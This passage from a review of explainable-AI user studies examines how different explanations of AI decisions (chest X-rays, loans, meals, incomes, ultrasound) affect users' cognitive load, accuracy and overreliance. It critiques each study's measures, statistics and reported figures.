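*exploRNN* (2020) compared an interactive visual explanation of recurrent neural networks, a type of model for sequences such as text, with a written explanation. Participants filled in a questionnaire that separates the loads and took an 11-point test with separate questions for recall, comprehension and transfer. They were learning how a kind of network works rather than why it produced a particular result, but research on decisions could use the same design. In a study of the loan letter, applicants could first recall the score needed for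 approval, then say whether a clean payment record would have been enough, and finally predict the result for someone who is average except for losing 3 points for debt and 2 for missed payments.

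## Studies that measure total load

Most user studies of explained decisions report a single load score, either from one rating after each decision or from the NASA-TLX at the end. Both measures are quick and suit almost any task. Even these studies are scarce. For *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) searched five databases and found 2,814 publications that looked relevant at first. Only 17 dealt with how explanations affect load, and only five of those had tested it.

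A measure of total load can show that one version of an explanation takes more effort than another, if similar people read both, but it can't show which kind of load changed. If the lender labels the bars in its chart and also asks applicants why a clean payment record would not have been enough, the total could stay the same even if the labels reduced extraneous load and the question increased germane load.

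Comparisons with no explanation are harder to interpret because the help people receive may also leave them with less to do, as in the egg-cooker experiment.

### Five explanations of a chest X-ray

Herm analysed answers from 246 medical students, most of whom had little or no experience with AI. Each student judged whether six chest X-rays showed COVID-19. One X-ray had no explanation, and each of the other five had a different kind. After each X-ray, the students rated their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The explanations came from a neural network that had classified about 96% of its validation images correctly.

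| Explanation | What it shows | Median effort | Correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the X-ray | 6 | 49% | 73 |
| "How" | How the system works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 |
| "How to" | A change that would alter the result (a counterfactual) | 5 | 65% | 50 |
| "What else" | Similar X-rays with the same result | 4 | 68% | 60 |
| "Why not" | Why the system didn't give the other result | 3 | 81% | 39 |
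| "Why" | The area that mattered to the system | 2 | 87% | 35 |

For the refused loan, a "how" explanation would describe the scoring software as a whole, and a "why" explanation would be something like the table of points.

The students did best with the explanations they found least demanding, as cognitive load theory predicts. But Herm prepared only two X-rays for each kind of explanation, one showing an infection and one not, and each student saw one of the two. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but two unusually clear X-rays could still have made one kind of explanation look better than it was.

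### The mental efficiency formula

Herm combined effort, accuracy and time into one score for each explanation. The method comes from a formula that Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer published in 1993:

efficiency = (z-score for performance − z-score for effort) / √2

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result is above or below the average. An efficiency above zero means that people did better than their effort would lead one to expect. (The √2 turns the result into a distance on a graph of performance against effort.)

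Suppose readers of one loan letter answer questions half a standard deviation better than average and report half a standard deviation less effort. Their efficiency is (0.5 + 0.5)/√2, or 0.71. Readers of a second letter answer no better than average but report a full standard deviation less effort. Their efficiency is (0 + 1)/√2, which is also 0.71. The formula rates the two letters equally, although only the first improved understanding.

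Herm's version multiplies performance by speed before subtracting effort. Students without an explanation were slower and less accurate than average, so with z-scores both values would be negative and their product would be positive. Being slow would then make these students look more efficient.

The published scores don't seem to use z-scores, however. For "why", rough z-scores are 0.4 for performance, 0.8 for speed and −1.4 for effort, which would give an efficiency of about 1.2. Herm reports 0.34. Rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, with 125 seconds as the slowest time, gives a much closer result:

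(0.87 × 0.724 − 0.167) / √2 ≈ 0.33

The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the other five published scores. If Herm did rescale the measures like this, zero no longer marks the average, and a positive score doesn't mean people did better than expected. "Why" came first on effort, accuracy and time, so the formula wasn't needed to rank it first overall.

### Where the correlation of −0.86 comes from

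Herm also reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, with p = 0.024. Across 246 people, a correlation that strong would have a p-value very close to zero. The correlation between effort and time was weaker, at 0.45, but its p-value was far below one in a billion. The stronger correlation can have the higher p-value only if it was calculated from far fewer data points.

The correlation almost certainly rests on seven data points. Herm plots the share of correct answers at each of the seven effort ratings. Seven points can fall in 5,040 different orders, and 120 of these (a proportion of 0.024) give a correlation at least as strong as 0.86 in either direction.

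The correlation therefore describes averages over large groups of answers, and is weak evidence of whether one student's rating predicts that student's accuracy. It also pools answers given with different explanations. Many of the low ratings must come from "why", where most students were right, and many of the high ones from X-rays without an explanation, where half were wrong. The same correlation could therefore appear even if effort and accuracy were unrelated among students who had the same explanation. Answers with the lowest effort rating were not the most accurate. Herm suggests that there may have been too few of them, or that people get careless when a task feels too easy.

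### Agreeing with the system or understanding it

Without an explanation, the students did no better than chance, so their later success must have come largely from what the system gave them. A student who worked out the system's answer and copied it would have been right about 96% of the time without understanding anything. "Why not" explanations almost reveal the answer, since there were only two possible results.

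Suppose that a share *s* of the students copied the system and the rest guessed. To match the result for "why":

0.96 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.87

This gives *s* = 0.80, so the group would score 87% if four students in five copied the system and the rest guessed. For "why not", two thirds would have to copy. The calculation assumes that the system was as accurate on Herm's few X-rays as on its validation images. It doesn't show that anyone copied, but copying would produce the same results. Herm also saw possible signs of overreliance, especially with the simpler explanations, and recommended testing whether people can spot wrong recommendations.

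### Easy decisions that were wrong

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) included some wrong AI recommendations. Its 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications with 11 attributes each. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: a set of similar applicants, a chart of feature weights, a rule or three counterfactuals.

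Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it. The AI was right about only five of these. After each decision, people rated how difficult it had been from 1 to 7, which is not quite the same as how much effort they had made. These are the averages for people who saw the AI's predictions:

| AI's prediction | AI's confidence | Followed the AI | Difficulty |
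|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2 applications) | High | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| Right (3 applications) | Low | 57.2% | 3.8 |
| Wrong (1 application) | Low | 72.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong (2 applications) | High | 79.2% | 3.4 |

For each of two high-confidence applications, 85.4% of people followed the AI, and the average difficulty rating was 3.3. The AI was right about the first and wrong about the second, so 85.4% of people decided correctly on the first and 14.6% on the second. A study that used only the first application would have looked like evidence that people make good decisions when they find them easy.

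These averages include people who had no explanation, so they can't show that explanations caused the overreliance. The AI's confidence did make people more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with the AI and lowered difficulty ratings by 0.41 points.

Cau and Spano also report that counterfactuals lowered load and increased reliance when the AI was right, even though people rated them as harder to understand than feature weights. The evidence is weaker than the claim because it comes from follow-up analyses of interactions (−0.48 points for load, p = 0.0009). An interaction shows only that the effect of counterfactuals differed between right and wrong predictions, so load may have fallen when the AI was right or risen when it was wrong.

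The accuracy figures suggest that counterfactuals may instead have helped people reject bad advice, possibly by making them work harder on those applications. If wrong predictions are the baseline in the statistical model, as the wording implies, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 0.87 on the log-odds scale when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. When the AI is right, being accurate means following its prediction, so reliance on correct predictions can hardly have risen. However, in the planned test of accuracy, the effect of counterfactuals did not meet the study's threshold (p = 0.0149, with p < 0.01 required).

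People can be poor at telling good advice from bad even on everyday subjects. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's choice but no explanation. People switched to the AI's choice 94 times out of 203 (46%) when it was wrong and their own had been right, and 200 times out of 481 (42%) when it was right and their own had been wrong.

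Explanations may both reduce and increase how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people AI advice on classifying prices, with or without showing the features behind it. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more switches. The experiment varied only the explanation, so the links through perceived competence and responsibility are correlations.

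### An index computed from the content

Each participant in the diabetes study saw the AI's choice of meal and then one of six additions to it, with 18 people per group. Chen and colleagues computed an "explanation information load" for each addition from its content rather than from participants' ratings of difficulty. The index is a logarithm of the number of parts, such as the length of a text or the number of bars in a chart. It leaves out the photographs of the meals, which everyone saw.

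| Addition | Index |
|---|---|
| Confidence levels for the AI and the participant | 0.602 |
| Chart of past performance | 0.602 |
| Entering one's own confidence and an estimate of the AI's | 1.204 |
| Written explanation | 1.520 |
| Photographs with the foods marked and labelled | 1.749 |
| Questions to think about | 1.965 |

The formulas use base-2 logarithms, but the results seem to use base 10. For instance, the performance chart has four bars, and log₂ 4 is 2, while log₁₀ 4 is 0.602. The difference in base doesn't change the order of the six additions.

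A more serious flaw is that the index ignores element interactivity. A sentence about how debt changes the penalty for missed payments would score the same as an equally long list of unrelated facts. The confidence levels and the performance chart also have the same index score, although Chen and colleagues report a significant gain in accuracy only for the confidence levels (p = 0.004, against 0.092 for the chart).

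Chen and colleagues asked people how mentally demanding the task was, but averaged the answer with a rating of how consistent the AI's choices seemed. The combined scores didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.262), and a difference would have been hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues also contradict themselves on accuracy. They report in one passage that the labelled photographs improved it significantly and the written explanations did not, but report the opposite in the discussion. The study therefore can't establish their conclusion that a moderate information load is best.

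### Demand and stress in breast cancer diagnosis

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnose ultrasound images in five sessions of ten images each. They worked alone in the first session and saw an AI's diagnosis in the second. The next three sessions added, in turn, the probability of each diagnosis, the tumour's location, and how certain the AI was about different parts of that location. After each session, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The table shows how these ratings changed from the second session, when the clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis.

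| Information added to the diagnosis | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Probabilities, location and certainty about the location | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the rise of 0.39 in stress was significant (p = 0.015), and one such result in six comparisons could easily be chance. According to the discussion section, the most detailed display increased mental demand, but the clinicians rated it slightly less demanding than the diagnosis alone. Everyone went through the sessions in the same order, so practice may have reduced the demand and tiredness may have added to the stress. Averaging the stress and demand ratings would have shown hardly any change.

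The paper also concludes that clinicians relied too much on the AI when it was confident. It reports that accuracy fell by 0.015 with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 0.087 with low confidence (p = 0.675). These p-values are probably swapped, because they make the much smaller drop the significant one and imply standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.21. Switching them gives standard errors of 0.036 and 0.037. If so, the clinicians did worse when the AI was unsure, perhaps because those images were harder, and the result is no evidence of overreliance.

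### Similar load in five groups

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found that cognitive load was almost the same whatever participants were shown. Evaluative AI is Tim Miller's proposal that systems should offer evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income.

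| What people saw | Load (NASA-TLX) | Seconds per person judged | Error (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.264 | 41 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation | 0.275 | 41 | 0.173 |
| Evidence | 0.292 | 56 | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.270 | 57 | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.280 | 52 | 0.230 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimated probability and what was true, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would give 0.25. Neither load nor error differed significantly between the groups, but people who received evidence took longer.

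People with AI may have read more and thought less. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.08 facts about the individuals, while the groups with AI averaged between 1.59 and 2.01. If the evidence took effort to read but saved people from weighing the facts themselves, their total load could stay the same. The NASA-TLX can't confirm this. In the evaluative AI group, only 57 of 91 people opened both sides of the evidence every time.

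The experiment could also have missed a small difference. The largest gap in load was 0.028, or about 0.23 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and Kornowicz's experiment had between 62 and 91.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People and task | What each person saw | Load measure | Result for load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
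| Herm | 246 medical students, X-rays | Every kind of explanation | Effort, after each X-ray | Lower with every explanation, lowest with "why" |
| Cau and Spano | 288 people online, loans | One kind, or none | Difficulty, after each loan | Lower when the AI was confident |
| *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 28 clinicians, ultrasound | Every kind, in a fixed order | Demand and stress, after each session | Demand about the same, stress higher with location |
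| Chen and colleagues | 108 people online, meals | One kind | Demand averaged with consistency, at the end | No significant difference |
| Kornowicz | 375 people online, incomes | One kind, or none | NASA-TLX, at the end | No significant difference |

Herm's students could compare the explanations and rated each one straight away, so a rating of 2 may partly have meant "easier than the last one". Kornowicz's participants saw only one version and rated it after they had finished. This alone could make differences look larger in Herm's study.

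The tasks also differed in how much effort there was to save. Without help, Herm's students found the X-rays very demanding and did about as well as if they had guessed. Kornowicz's control group reported a load of only 0.264, apparently out of 1, and did better than guessing. The AI model's Brier score on these cases was 0.178, so its predictions could help them only a little. Kornowicz points out that evidence added at most about 16 seconds, which may not be enough to feel like extra work.

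Counterfactuals were among the most demanding explanations in Herm's study, but Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals could lower load. Herm's counterfactuals were about X-rays and required readers to think about a different image. Cau and Spano's were about loans and appeared as three rows of a table with the changed values highlighted, and participants had practised with them eight times. The format or the practice could explain the different results, but so could the rating question, since Herm asked about effort and Cau and Spano asked about difficulty. Finding out would require giving both kinds of counterfactual to the same people with the same question.

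### A theory of depleted autonomy

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a theory of why explanations sometimes help and sometimes harm. They argue that reading an explanation makes people question their own judgement, which takes up working memory. Once the load is too high, it weakens people's autonomy, meaning their sense of control over the decision. If autonomy falls far enough, people stop using the system.

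In the model, autonomy grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on *I*, the amount of information:

rate = μ₀ − β*I* − γ*I*²

Here μ₀ is how fast autonomy grows without any explanation, and β and γ determine how quickly information reduces it. With invented values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 per minute, the rate is zero at *I* = 1, so average autonomy stays level. At *I* = 2 the rate is −0.04, and average autonomy falls by a third in ten minutes. The model also includes random variation to represent wandering attention, and it assumes that people with more working memory can lose more autonomy before they give up.

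Margondai and Mouloua take their human data from other researchers' experiments. In one, physicians supposedly got 55% right with general explanations and 81–87% with explanations of the particular case. Margondai and Mouloua credit these figures to a 2021 paper by Wanner and others, but the numbers match Herm's, and Herm tested students. They wrote the equations themselves and checked them with computer simulations, which can show only what the equations imply. Finding out whether people lose their sense of control in this way would require an experiment. Margondai and Mouloua propose several, such as asking people to rate their control every 30 seconds while the amount of explanation varies.

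The theory's assumption that load rises with the amount of information fits some of the existing data badly. Herm's students reported the most effort when they had no explanation, and Kornowicz's participants did not report a significantly higher load when they received extra evidence. Oddly, the equations also imply that everyone eventually stops using the system if the random ups and downs are large enough, even with no explanation and even while average autonomy is rising.

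The theory predicts that overloaded people will turn away from the AI. They could just as easily stop checking and agree with it. Most people did agree with the wrong loan predictions, though they didn't report much difficulty. Researchers could test this with loan officers by varying the length of the explanations over a day's files and including some wrong recommendations. They would then record whether officers with long explanations ignore the system more often or accept whatever it recommends.
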